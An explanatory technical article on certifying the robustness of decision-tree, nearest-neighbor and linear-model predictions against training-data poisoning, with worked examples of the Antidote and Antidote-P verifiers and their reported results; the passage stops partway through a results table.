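# Verifying poisoning robustness of decision trees, nearest neighbors and linear models

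## The question and the number of possible training sets

Data poisoning is the manipulation of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns, in order to change its later predictions. A lender, for example, might have a table of 1,000 past loans. Each row describes one borrower (income, debts, years in the current job) and carries a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". This table is the training set. The learner is the procedure that turns a training set into a model, which is a function that predicts a label from a new applicant's description. If many of the rows came from outsiders, such as brokers, someone who wants a loan could add a few invented borrowers who resemble him and are all labelled "repaid". *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same example, in which a loan applicant tampers with the training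 data so that the resulting model approves him.

The lender cannot check every row by hand and may never learn which ones are false. It may still be possible to prove that a particular applicant would have received the same answer without the false rows. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) gave what they believed was the first method for proving this. Their method and its successors deal with learners simple enough to analyze: decision trees, which pass an applicant through a chain of yes/no questions; nearest neighbors, which takes a vote among the most similar past borrowers; and linear models, which add up the applicant's features, each multiplied by a weight.

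### When a prediction is robust

Write T for the training set the lender holds, L for the learner and x for the new applicant. Then L(T) is the model and L(T)(x) is its prediction for x. Let Δ(T) be the collection of all training sets the lender might have held instead, given what an attacker is able to do. The prediction for x is robust if

for all T' in Δ(T): L(T')(x) = L(T)(x).

Everything now depends on what goes into Δ(T). Drews and colleagues assume an attacker who has inserted at most n examples. The number n is the budget, and the collection is

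Δn(T) = { T' ⊆ T : |T \ T'| ≤ n },

which means every set that results from deleting at most n examples from T.

The lender holds the table T as it stands after the attacker has added rows, so the possible clean tables are found by deleting rows. Suppose seven rows are invented and the budget is ten. The clean table is then T without those seven rows, which is a member of Δ10(T). The lender does not know which member it is, but if every member leads to the same prediction, the clean one does too, and the invented rows made no difference to this applicant. The lender does not have to guess what an invented row might look like, since any such rows are already in the table.

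The definition is also stricter than the lender needs. Most tables in Δ10(T) are missing honest rows. If training on just one of them changes the prediction, the prediction is non-robust, even if training on the true clean table would not change it.

Treating the learner as a function L assumes that the same training set always produces the same model, so a learner that breaks ties at random does not qualify as it stands. Drews and colleagues handle ties in tree learning by tracking every possible outcome. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, instead rank the training examples in advance, for instance by a cryptographic hash of each one, so that ties in distance are always broken the same way.

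### Other attackers, other budgets

Insertion is only one threat model, or assumption about what the attacker may do to the training set. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) defines the possible training sets for missing examples and for wrong labels, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) defines them for replaced examples.

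| What the attacker did to produce T | Training sets to check | How many there are |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted up to n examples | T with up to n examples deleted | Finite |
| Removed up to n examples | T with up to n arbitrary examples added | Infinite if a feature can be any real number |
| Replaced up to n examples | T with up to n examples swapped for arbitrary ones | Infinite if a feature can be any real number |
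| Flipped up to n labels | T with up to n labels changed | Finite |

A milder version of replacement lets the attacker alter up to n examples, but only within a fixed distance of their original values. All of these sets can also model faulty data when there is no attacker. Meyer and colleagues have in mind ordinary faults, such as loan requests rejected out of prejudice or a survey that skipped low-income neighborhoods.

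Papers also differ in whether they start from a clean training set that an attacker could still change or from one that may already be poisoned. The distinction doesn't matter for label flips, because flipping a label back is also a label flip. For insertion and removal the roles swap, because undoing one requires the other. Deleting up to n examples from T covers both an attacker who has already inserted n examples and one who is about to delete n from a clean T.

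Comparing budgets across papers is therefore risky. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a defense that trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, measure an attack by the number of examples that appear in only one of the two training sets, original or poisoned. A relabeled example then counts as two changes, because the old record is removed and a new one is added. Jia and colleagues count it as one. A budget of ten therefore covers ten relabeled borrowers under Jia and colleagues' count, but only five under Levine and Feizi's. Under Δ10(T) it covers none, since every set in that collection is a subset of T with its original labels.

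Gupta and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of flips with which an attack succeeds. They note that other authors prefer the largest number at which every attack fails, which is one less. Robustness values in two papers may therefore differ by one only because the papers define robustness differently.

### What a certificate does not claim

A certificate is a proof that the prediction for one input is robust at a given budget. A lender's certificate for one applicant does not cover the next, whose prediction may depend on a couple of training rows. Levine and Feizi contrast this kind of guarantee with an older kind, which bounds a classifier's average accuracy on the assumption that clean training data and test data come from the same distribution. A certificate needs no assumption about distributions, and it applies to a particular applicant, which a bound on average accuracy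 does not.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. If the learner is bad or the unpoisoned rows are misleading, every training set in Δn(T) may lead to the same wrong prediction, and the certificate is still valid. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) point out in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that robustness does not depend on the true label of x, so one can check it for a new applicant before knowing whether they will repay.

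If the true labels are known, one can compute certified accuracy, a lower bound on test accuracy that holds for every attack within the budget. The simplest such bound is the fraction of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified. If 80 of 100 test applicants have certificates and the model is right about 70 of those 80, no attack within the budget can reduce accuracy on this test set below 70%.

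The budget is the user's assumption. Li and colleagues describe someone who collects data from doubtful sources but is confident that at most n examples are bad. A certificate at n = 10 does not guarantee robustness to 11 poisoned examples, and it does not identify which examples are poisoned.

### Counting the training sets

In principle the definition comes with its own test: retrain on every member of Δn(T) and compare the predictions. The number of members is

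|Δn(T)| = Σ C(|T|, i), summed from i = 0 to n,

where C(|T|, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of |T|. The formula in Drews and colleagues starts the sum at i = 1, which leaves out T itself. This looks like a slip, because their definition includes T and their own worked count does too. That count is for a toy dataset of 13 points with a budget of 2: there are 78 ways to delete two points, 13 ways to delete one and 1 way to delete none, so 92 trees to train.

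Training 92 trees is easy, but with 1,000 examples and a budget of 10, roughly the lender's situation, there are about 10^23 possible training sets. Retraining on all of them at a billion per second would take more than eight million years, and raising the budget from 10 to 11 would multiply that by about 90. Drews and colleagues also work with 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, a standard test problem. With a budget of 50, less than 0.4% of the images, there are about 10^141 possible training sets.

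With two classes, choosing which labels to flip is the same counting problem as choosing which examples to delete, so the same formula applies. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 women, up to 1% of whom may have wrongly received a negative label, and count more than 10^23 possible datasets. When examples with real-valued features may be missing or replaced, the possible datasets cannot be enumerated even in principle.

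Falsification, or showing that a prediction is not robust, takes only one training set that changes the prediction, and a lucky search may find one early. Showing that a prediction is robust is harder because it requires accounting for all 10^23 sets. Even if a million random retrainings all agree, one of the remaining sets could still change the prediction. An attacker picks the worst case, which random sampling is likely to miss.

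### Sound, complete and exact

A method is sound if it never calls a prediction robust when it is not, and complete if it always finds a proof when the prediction is robust. A method with both properties is exact, meaning it always determines correctly whether a prediction is robust. Plain enumeration is exact given unlimited time, but a time limit can stop it before it reaches an answer, so Li and colleagues let their procedures return "certified", "falsified" or "unknown".

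A verifier must be sound, since a certificate that might be false is of no use to the lender. Completeness is optional, and much of the work on this problem gives it up for speed. Antidote, the tool that Drews and colleagues built for decision trees, is sound but not complete. When it fails to certify a prediction, the user cannot tell whether the prediction is fragile or the analysis was too coarse.

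The papers use "verification", "certification" and "exact" inconsistently. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reserves "verification" for methods that are sound and complete and "certification" for methods that are only sound. Drews and colleagues call their incomplete method verification. Meyer and colleagues write in their introduction that they "exactly certify" decision-tree learners, but then explain that their method can miss robust inputs and cannot falsify robustness. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses "exact" to mean both sound and complete. Its main procedure either proves robustness or produces a set of altered labels that changes the prediction by more than the allowed amount.

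### Three ways around enumeration

Abstract interpretation comes from the analysis of computer programs. It runs a program once on a compact description of many inputs, with each step designed so that the result covers everything the real inputs could produce. Here the program is the learner and the inputs are training sets. In an example from Drews and colleagues, a branch of a small decision tree holds seven white points and two black ones. Removing up to two points leaves the share of white points between 5/7 and 1. Because this whole interval is above one half, we know without listing the possible subsets that the branch predicts "white" for all of them.

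However, the description may also cover cases that cannot occur. Suppose ten past borrowers fall in the same branch as the applicant, seven who repaid and three who defaulted, and the budget is three deletions. The worst real case deletes three who repaid, which leaves four out of seven, still a majority. A cruder calculation bounds the two counts separately, giving four to seven who repaid and seven to ten borrowers in total. Its lowest possible share is 4/10, which no actual deletion produces, since only four who repaid remain only when the total has dropped to seven. Because 4/10 is below one half, the proof fails even though the prediction is robust. Such a method is still sound, because its intervals always contain the true values, but it cannot prove that a prediction is not robust, because the training set that seems to change the answer may not exist.

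For some learners, a closed formula gives the attacker's best move, so the simulation is unnecessary. Nearest neighbors is the simplest example. Suppose seven of an applicant's nine nearest neighbors repaid and two defaulted, and a poisoned example can at worst turn one vote for "repaid" into a vote for "defaulted". Two poisoned examples bring the vote to five against four and cannot overturn it, but a third could. The formula depends only on the gap between the vote counts, and the time needed to evaluate it does not grow with the number of possible training sets.

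The remaining approach writes the question as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with constraints in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. For label flips, each training example gets a variable that equals 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 if not, and further constraints tie the labels to the model. A solver can then look for the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction, or for the most damage the attacker can do with at most n flips. It splits the problem into cases, computes a bound on what the attacker could achieve in each, and discards groups of cases whose bounds are no better than the best attack found so far.

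When the best attack found matches the bound, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, any attack it has found is still a real attack, and the bound is still a sound but weaker certificate. Solvers often run out of time because mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such program quickly. Sosnin and colleagues encoded the entire training run of a linear model with 100 training examples as one such program, and the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only for budgets below six flipped labels.

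## How Antidote trains a decision tree on every subset at once

Decision-tree learning is mostly counting. For each income threshold, the learner counts how many past borrowers below and above it repaid, then keeps the threshold that best separates those who repaid from those who didn't. Deleting a few rows changes each count by at most that many. Drews and colleagues used this observation to build Antidote, which runs the learner once with ranges in place of exact counts.

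### Greedy learning on 13 points

The running example is the toy dataset of 13 points that would take 92 trees to check by enumeration. Each point has one numerical feature, x, and is either white or black. The points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. There are no points at 5 or 6.

The learner divides the points with a split, a yes/no question of the form x ≤ c. Points that satisfy the question go left and the others go right. A good split leaves each side with mostly one class. To measure this, the learner uses Gini impurity,

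ent(T) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i), summed over the classes i,

where p_i is the fraction of points in T that belong to class i. Gini impurity is the chance that two points drawn at random from T, with replacement, have different classes. It is 0 if all the points share a class and 1/2 if two classes are equally common. The score of a split φ adds up the impurities of the two sides, each multiplied by its number of points:

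score(T, φ) = |Tφ| · ent(Tφ) + |T¬φ| · ent(T¬φ).

Here Tφ is the set of points that satisfy φ and T¬φ is the rest. Lower scores are better.

The split x ≤ 10 puts seven white and two black points on the left. Their impurity is 2 · 7/9 · 2/9, or about 0.35. The right side is all black and adds nothing, so the score is the left side's impurity times its nine points, or 3.11, the lowest of any split on this dataset. For x ≤ 11, Drews and colleagues print a score of about 3.2, which should be 4.2 because the left side then has ten points with an impurity of 0.42. The correction doesn't change which split is best.

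The learner is greedy, meaning that it picks the best single split without considering how it affects later splits. It repeats this on each side until it reaches a maximum depth or runs out of useful splits. A new input follows the splits to a final group of points, and the tree predicts the most common class in that group. With one split allowed, an input of 5 goes left at x ≤ 10 and the tree predicts white.

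### Building only the path that one input follows

Antidote analyzes a slimmed-down version of this procedure, which Drews and colleagues call DTrace. DTrace takes the training set together with the input x whose prediction is in question, and repeats the following steps up to d times, where d is the maximum depth:

1. If all the remaining points have the same class, stop.
2. Find the split with the lowest score. If no split leaves points on both sides, stop.
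3. Keep the points on the same side of the split as x and throw away the others.

At the end, DTrace predicts the most common class among the remaining points. It applies the same tests to x as the full tree would, so the prediction is the same. Running DTrace on every possible input would rebuild the whole tree, path by path.

DTrace simplifies the proof a great deal because it stores only a set of training points and the most recent split, never a whole tree. Its prediction depends only on the points that remain at the end. Two trees trained on slightly different tables can have different splits, in a different order, and different shapes, so it is hard to find a compact description that covers an enormous set of trees. An analysis of DTrace needs a compact description only of sets of training sets. The drawback is that DTrace must run again for every new input, but this adds little work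 in practice because a certificate covers only one input anyway.

### A training set and a number

Antidote describes Δn(T) compactly as a pair ⟨T, n⟩, a training set and a budget. At the start, this pair represents exactly the collection of tables the lender cares about. For the lender's table of 1,000 rows and a budget of 10, Antidote stores the 1,000 rows and the number 10 instead of about 10^23 tables.

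Every later step changes T and n without ever listing the subsets. Suppose the learner keeps only the points that satisfy a split φ. If the attacker's points number at most n in the whole table, at most n of them satisfy φ, so the new pair is

⟨Tφ, min(n, |Tφ|)⟩.

The minimum is needed because nobody can delete more points than Tφ contains. With a budget of 2, keeping the left side of x ≤ 10 turns the pair ⟨13 points, 2⟩ into ⟨9 points, 2⟩. For a fixed split, this step loses no precision, because every way of deleting up to two of those nine points comes from some way of deleting up to two of the thirteen.

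Losses begin when Antidote has to merge two pairs into one. It does so whenever the learner could have gone two ways, and the operation is called a join:

⟨T1, n1⟩ ⊔ ⟨T2, n2⟩ = ⟨T1 ∪ T2, max(|T1 \ T2| + n2, |T2 \ T1| + n1)⟩.

The merged training set must contain every point in T1 and T2. Getting from it to a subset of T1 requires deleting the points that came only from T2, plus up to n1 more. The new budget must be at least the larger of this total and the corresponding total for T2.

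In an example from Drews and colleagues, T consists of the nine points up to 10, the budget is 1, the input is 4, and two splits, x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4, are both still possible. The first sends the input right, to the five points {4, 7, 8, 9, 10}, and the second sends it left, to {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. The join has all nine points again and a budget of 4 + 1 = 5. Before the join, the two pairs together represented 12 training sets. The joined pair represents 382, including the set of the four white points 7, 8, 9 and 10 but also sets such as {0, 2, 8, 10} that neither split could have produced. It is less precise than the pair Antidote had before the split, even though splitting is supposed to narrow down the data.

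### From counts to intervals

Antidote next needs the class fractions p_i, from which it computes impurity. Let c_i be the number of points of class i in T. Deleting up to n points leaves between c_i − n and c_i of them, out of a total between |T| − n and |T|. Dividing one range by the other gives the naive interval

[ max(0, c_i − n) / |T| , c_i / (|T| − n) ],

with the upper end capped at 1. On the left side of x ≤ 10, with a budget of 2, white gets [5/9, 1] and black gets [0, 2/7]. The 5/9 is too low, like the 4/10 in the example of the ten borrowers, because no deletion leaves five white points out of nine.

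The full paper by Drews and colleagues also gives the optimal interval in a footnote. To push the share of class i as low as possible, the attacker's best move is to delete n points of that class, and each deletion lowers the total as well. To push the share up, he deletes n points of other classes. The result is

[ max(0, c_i − n) / (|T| − n) , min(c_i, |T| − n) / (|T| − n) ].

White's interval on the left side is now [5/7, 1], and some pair of deletions attains each end. This interval costs no more to compute than the naive one. (If n equals |T|, every point may be gone, and Antidote uses [0, 1] for every class.)

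Antidote then computes the impurity formula with intervals instead of numbers. To add two intervals, it adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together, and it multiplies nonnegative intervals the same way. For white, the term p(1 − p) becomes [5/7, 1] · [0, 2/7] = [0, 2/7], and black's term is also [0, 2/7], so the impurity of the left side lies in [0, 4/7]. Antidote multiplies this by the range of possible sizes, [7, 9], and gets [0, 36/7], or about [0, 5.14]. The right side has four black points and no white ones, so with optimal intervals its impurity is exactly 0. Adding the two sides gives the split x ≤ 10 a score in [0, 5.14].

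With naive intervals, the upper end would be 8.57. Part of the difference comes from the right side, where the naive formula gives black's share a range of 1/2 to 1, even though that side has no white points and deletions can't add any.

Even the optimal version overestimates the score of x ≤ 10, giving an upper bound of 5.14 when the true score never exceeds 3.11 after any deletions. Interval arithmetic computes an impurity of 4/7, which no subset has, by taking p = 1 in one factor and 1 − p = 2/7 in the other, although the second value requires p = 5/7. It then multiplies that impurity by nine, the point count before any deletions.

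### Keeping every split that might be best

The ordinary learner picks the split with the lowest score. When scores are intervals, there may be no single lowest one, so Antidote keeps a set of candidate splits. It finds the lowest upper end among the intervals and keeps every split whose interval starts at or below that value.

Discarding the rest is safe. On every training set that ⟨T, n⟩ stands for, the split that set the bar scores at most the bar, so any split whose lower end lies above the bar does worse. Some of the remaining splits may not be best on any real subset, but Antidote cannot tell which.

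The same rule handles ties. If two splits have equal scores on some subset, the learner may choose either. Their intervals must overlap, so both splits stay in the set.

Splits with only a few points on one side need extra care. The split x ≤ 0 has a single point on its left. If someone deletes that point, all the data lies on one side and the learner can no longer use the split. Antidote therefore cannot use this split's score as the threshold for ruling out other splits, because the learner might choose one of them when this split is unavailable. Drews and colleagues refine their definition to handle such cases.

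In the filtering step, Antidote finds which side of each surviving split the input x falls on and keeps the points on that side, paired with their budget. It then joins the resulting pairs into one. This is the abstract counterpart of discarding the points on the other side of a split from x.

Filtering also loses track of which deletions make a split best. Antidote may keep a split because it would be best if the attacker had inserted two particular points. After filtering by that split, Antidote again allows any two deletions among the remaining points, including ones under which the learner would have chosen a different split.

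### Stopping early and the final check

DTrace stops when all its points share a class, and here too Antidote has to allow for both stopping and continuing. For each class i, it checks whether deleting the points of all other classes fits within the budget. On the left side of x ≤ 10 with a budget of 2, deleting the black points 0 and 4 leaves seven white points and a remaining budget of 0, so ⟨7 white points, 0⟩ goes down the branch that stops. An all-black set is impossible because it would take seven deletions.

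For the branch that continues, Antidote passes on the original pair unchanged. A precise analysis would remove the single-class sets, since a learner with one of them would have stopped, but a pair ⟨T, n⟩ cannot express "Δ2(T) except for one subset". Keeping the extra set preserves soundness but loses a little precision. Antidote handles the other stopping condition, that no usable split exists, similarly, by including a special "no split" marker in its set of candidates.

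When the loop ends, Antidote computes an interval for each class's share in the final pair. A class dominates if the lower end of its interval is strictly above the upper end of every other class's interval. The comparison is strict because the learner could choose either class in a tie.

In their soundness theorem, Drews and colleagues prove that if one class dominates in the final pair, the prediction for x is robust at budget n. The proof follows an arbitrary training set T' from Δn(T) through the run. At the start, ⟨T, n⟩ covers T'. They prove separately for each operation that if the current pair covers the points DTrace holds on T', the next pair covers the points DTrace holds one step later. The final pair therefore covers the points DTrace is left with on T'. If white dominates there, DTrace predicts white on T', and because T' was arbitrary, it predicts white on every training set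 in Δn(T). Meyer and colleagues, whose later tool extends Antidote to other kinds of faulty data, also require each operation to preserve coverage. For example, the interval for a class fraction must contain the true fraction for every training set under consideration.

The theorem has no converse, since the sets that keep a class from dominating may have crept in through joins and interval arithmetic.

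### Thresholds between real numbers

So far the list of possible splits has been fixed in advance. For real-valued features, learners usually choose thresholds from the data, halfway between two neighboring values. The threshold between the points at 4 and 7 would be 5.5.

Deleting points moves these midpoints. Without the point at 4, the neighbors are 3 and 7 and the threshold is 5. Without 3 and 4, the threshold drops to 4.5, and an input of 5 that used to go left now goes right. If Antidote used only the midpoints of the full table T, it would miss thresholds that a real learner could pick on a smaller table, and a proof could be wrong.

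Drews and colleagues therefore replace each midpoint with a whole gap. For neighboring values a and b, the symbolic split x ≤ [a, b) stands for every threshold from a up to but not including b. These thresholds all divide the points of T the same way, so Antidote computes only one score interval per gap, and there is at most one fewer gap than there are points. A new midpoint created by deletions always falls in an existing gap.

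Thresholds in the same gap between a and b can still send the new input to different sides. An input of a or less goes left whatever the threshold, and an input of b or more goes right. If the input is strictly between a and b, its side depends on the exact threshold, so Antidote keeps both sides. For example, an input of 5 lies in the gap between 4 and 7, so if that split remains a candidate, Antidote has to consider both the five points on the left and the eight on the right.

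### Box and Disjuncts

Joins cause most of the loss of precision, and Antidote offers two ways to handle them. The version described so far, called Box, always merges everything into one pair ⟨T, n⟩. It needs little memory, but a few dissimilar splits are enough to make the budget grow sharply, as in the example where it went from 1 to 5.

The other version, Disjuncts, keeps both pairs in a list where Box would join them, and runs each remaining step on each pair separately. At the end, every pair in the list must have the same dominant class. In the example with the input 4, Disjuncts would continue with two groups of five points, each with a budget of 1, and cover exactly the 12 training sets that filtering produced.

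Drews and colleagues note that the list can grow exponentially with depth. If ten splits remain at every level, four levels may produce 10,000 entries. Disjuncts removes only the imprecision caused by joining. It uses the same score intervals as Box, so each filtering step keeps the same unnecessary splits, and a single bad entry in the list is enough to prevent a proof.

### A robust prediction that Antidote cannot prove

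The 13-point example shows how this happens. A depth-1 tree classifies an input of 5 as white, and the method must determine whether the prediction would still be white if an attacker had inserted up to two of the points. In their overview, Drews and colleagues follow the input down the left branch of x ≤ 10, where white's share is at least 5/7, and a reader could conclude that the method proves the prediction robust. The calculation below is not in their paper. It applies their definitions, with the optimal probability intervals, to all twelve ways of splitting the points, using the value just below each gap as the threshold.

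The prediction is in fact robust. For two classes, a side with w white and b black points contributes 2wb/(w + b) to the score. Deleting a point never increases this quantity, so the score of x ≤ 10 never rises above its starting value of 3.11. Checking the possible deletions for the other splits gives the true lowest scores in the last column of the table.

| Split | Left side (white, black) | Right side (white, black) | Score on all 13 points | Lower end of Antidote's interval, n = 2 | True lowest score, n = 2 |
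|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0, 1 | 7, 5 | 5.83 | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| x ≤ 1 | 1, 1 | 6, 5 | 6.45 | 2.67 | 4.80 |
| x ≤ 2 | 2, 1 | 5, 5 | 6.33 | 2.25 | 4.44 |
| x ≤ 3 | 3, 1 | 4, 5 | 5.94 | 1.71 | 3.75 |
| x ≤ 4 | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | 6.40 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| x ≤ 7 | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | 6.10 | 0.80 | 3.43 |
| x ≤ 8 | 5, 2 | 2, 4 | 5.52 | 0 | 2.67 |
| x ≤ 9 | 6, 2 | 1, 4 | 4.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| x ≤ 10 | 7, 2 | 0, 4 | 3.11 | 0 | 0 |
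| x ≤ 11 | 7, 3 | 0, 3 | 4.20 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| x ≤ 12 | 7, 4 | 0, 2 | 5.09 | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| x ≤ 13 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 | 5.83 | 3.00 | 4.20 |

Only the splits from x ≤ 8 to x ≤ 12 can score 3.11 or lower, so the learner always picks one of them. All five send the input 5 to the left. On that side, white outnumbers black by at least three points in every split, so two deletions cannot remove white's majority. Training all 92 trees would lead to the same conclusion.

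Antidote's cutoff is 5.14, the upper end for x ≤ 10. Every number in the fifth column is below that, so Antidote keeps all twelve splits. One of them, x ≤ 4, sends the input 5 to the right branch, which has four white points (7 to 10) and four black ones (11 to 14). With two deletions allowed, each class's share of that branch can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, so neither class dominates.

Disjuncts has an entry for this split and fails on it. Box joins the results of all twelve splits and gets all 13 points with a budget of 9, so either class could have any share from 0 to 1. Treating the gap between 4 and 7 as a symbolic split doesn't help, since Antidote would then also keep the five points left of the gap. Three of them are white and two are black, so two deletions could reverse the majority.

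Antidote keeps x ≤ 4 as a candidate split because it underestimates the split's lowest score in two ways. The true lowest score is 4.00, which requires deleting the black points 0 and 4 on the left. Antidote scores the two sides independently and gives each the full budget, so it assumes that the attacker's points include 0 and 4 and also two white points on the right, four in total. This lowers the bound to 2.67. Interval arithmetic then halves the bound to 1.33 by combining values that cannot occur together, as it did when it raised the score of x ≤ 10 from 3.11 to 5.14.

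Repairing only one of the losses would not be enough, because x ≤ 4 would still survive. With exact arithmetic on each side but a double budget, its lower bound would be 2.67 against a bar of 3.11. With a shared budget but the same interval arithmetic, its lower bound would be 3.57 against a bar of 5.14. With both repairs, only the five splits that can actually win would remain, and Disjuncts would find the proof. Box would still fail, because joining the five left sides gives 11 points, seven white and four black, with a budget of 6, so white's share could fall as low as 1/5.

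The proof also fails with a smaller budget. At n = 1 the cutoff drops to 3.94, but x ≤ 4 has a lower bound of 3.57, so it remains a candidate. One deletion can also still break a four-to-four tie. The example is hard for its size, since a budget of two points out of 13 is about 15% of the data.

If the learner places its thresholds at midpoints, the full dataset gives a threshold of 10.5, and the prediction for an input of 11 is black. Deleting the training point at 11 moves the threshold to 11, so the input goes left and the prediction becomes white. This prediction is not robust even at a budget of 1, and Antidote cannot certify it because Antidote is sound. Antidote returns the same inconclusive answer for the input 5, even though deleting one or two points never changes that prediction.

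## What was proved for decision trees, including against flipped labels

In a realistic dataset a leaf can hold hundreds or thousands of examples, so a budget of ten barely changes its class shares. Antidote therefore does much better on such data than on the 13-point example, as long as the tree is shallow and the features don't have too many possible splits.

### Antidote on flowers, tumors and digits

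Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets. Iris has 120 training examples of three flower species. Mammographic Masses (664 examples) and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (456) are for distinguishing malignant tumors from benign ones. The last two are versions of the 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. One version keeps each image's 784 pixels as shades of gray, and the other rounds each pixel to black or white.

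They tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on every dataset. They began with a budget of n = 1 and tried to prove every test input robust. The inputs that passed went on to n = 2, then 4, and so on. When no input passed at the doubled budget, they searched between the last two budgets for a value at which some proofs still succeeded. An attempt succeeded if either Box or Disjuncts found a proof, and failed if the analysis was inconclusive, ran out of memory or took more than an hour. For the digits they used 100 random test images.

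On the gray images at depth 2, Antidote proved 38 of the 100 predictions robust at n = 64, which is about 0.5% of the training set. The proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10^174 training sets. For one image of a seven, Antidote found a proof at n = 192, or 1.5% of the data, in "around 1 minute" or 90 seconds (the paper gives both times). The depth-2 tree classifies 97.6% of the full test set correctly, so these proofs are about a learner that works on this task.

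The black-and-white images are easier, and on them the more precise method, Disjuncts, generally proved more than Box but used more time and memory. At depth 3 and n = 64, Disjuncts proved 52 predictions, using 32 seconds and 1,650 MB of memory on average. Box proved only 15, but needed just 0.7 seconds and 150 MB. Box occasionally proved more, as at depth 4 and n = 128, where it proved one prediction while Disjuncts always timed out. No Box run timed out anywhere in the evaluation, but Drews and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because Box runs stopped at smaller budgets and so Box was never run on many of the harder problems.

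Disjuncts becomes much slower as trees get deeper. With n = 64 on the same images, its average time was 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. Test accuracy rose only from 95.7% to 98.3% over those depths. Using depth 1 instead of depth 4 makes the analysis about 3,000 times faster and lowers accuracy by 2.6 points.

With gray pixels, every attempt at depth 3 timed out, even at a budget of 0.05%, which is six or seven images. A black-and-white pixel allows only one threshold, whereas a gray one allows up to 255. The extra thresholds create more splits with overlapping scores, and Disjuncts has to follow each one it cannot rule out.

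On Iris, a depth-1 tree has only two leaves for three species, and one of the leaves holds equal numbers of two species. Deleting a single training flower from that leaf breaks the tie and decides the prediction for every test flower that lands there, so no sound method could certify those predictions. At depth 2 the tree can split the tied leaf, which makes learning more stable and raises test accuracy from 20% to 90%.

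### Describing other faults in the data

Antidote covers only inserted rows. Meyer and colleagues extended it to other faults in a tool called Antidote-P. The user specifies a bias model, a function that takes the observed table T and returns all the tables that might have existed without the fault. The three basic bias models, MISS_m, FLIP_l and FAKE_k, allow for up to m missing rows, l wrong labels and k fake rows, respectively. FAKE_k(T) is the same set as Δk(T).

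Each kind of change can be restricted to rows that meet a condition. For example, a lender who suspects that past records were prejudiced against women could specify that at most five women were wrongly labeled "defaulted". Antidote-P then checks only changes to the labels of women marked as defaulters.

The user can also combine faults, and then the order of operations matters. Suppose one missing row belongs to a woman who repaid, and one woman's label may be wrong. If the row is added before the flip, the flip can change the new woman's label to "defaulted", which is impossible if the flip comes first. Meyer and colleagues prove that adding, then flipping, then deleting produces every table that any other order would, so Antidote-P always uses that order.

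### One leaf under label flips

Most of the abstract training run carries over from Antidote. The main change is in how far the class shares can move. If a set T contains c_i examples of class i, then up to l flips put that class's share in the interval

[ (c_i − min(l, c_i)) / |T| , (c_i + min(l, |T| − c_i)) / |T| ].

Flipping a label doesn't remove a point, so the denominator of each class's share stays fixed. In the 13-point example, the left side of the split x ≤ 10 has seven white points and two black ones. With up to two flips, white's share is in [5/9, 1] and black's is in [0, 4/9], so white stays in the majority. A third flip could leave four white points and five black ones. An attacker who could only delete points would need five deletions to force a tie, because each deletion narrows the gap between the classes by at most one, while a flip can narrow it by two.

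The intervals for the scores are looser than those for the shares. Interval arithmetic puts the impurity of the left side in [0, 8/9], although the Gini impurity of two classes never exceeds 1/2. The left side has nine points, so it contributes up to 8 to the score. The right side has four black points. Deletions could not make it impure, but two flips can turn half of it white, and interval arithmetic puts its contribution in [0, 4]. The score of the whole split is therefore in [0, 12], compared with [0, 5.14] for two deletions. The true score is at most 5.5, reached with one flip on each side.

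Repeating this for the other eleven splits gives upper ends above 12, so 12 is the cutoff for keeping a split. But no labelling of 13 points can score above 6.5, so the cutoff rules out none of the twelve splits. With thousands of points and only a few flipped labels, the intervals are narrow compared with the differences between splits, so the cutoff can rule some out.

Missing rows are easy to handle even though there may be infinitely many candidates, because only their labels affect the shares. With m missing rows, the share of class i lies between c_i / (|T| + m) and (c_i + m) / (|T| + m). Two missing rows in the leaf above would put white's share between 7/11 and 9/11. Meyer and colleagues prove that for any single fault, some real table attains each end of the interval. For combined faults, the interval may be wider than necessary.

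Conditions on which labels may be wrong narrow the interval by cutting off one side. In the paper's example, five job applicants scored above 3 on a test and four of them were hired. If any one of these labels could be wrong, the share of hires would lie between 3/5 and 1. If the only suspected error is a wrongful rejection of a Black applicant, and the rejected applicant is Black, the share lies between 4/5 and 1.

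### What Antidote-P certified

Meyer and colleagues ran Antidote-P, using the Disjuncts approach, on three datasets from fairness research: Adult Income (census records), COMPAS (criminal defendants, labeled by whether they reoffended) and Drug Consumption (a survey). They also used the black-and-white digits. For each dataset they used the smallest tree depth at which another level would add no more than 1% to accuracy. The depth was 1 for COMPAS and Drug Consumption, where the trees are 64% and 76% accurate, and 2 for the others.

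The table lists the percentage of test inputs that Antidote-P certified. The column headings give the budget as a percentage of the training set.

| Dataset (training rows) | Fault | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption (1,262) | Missing rows | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| | Flipped labels | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
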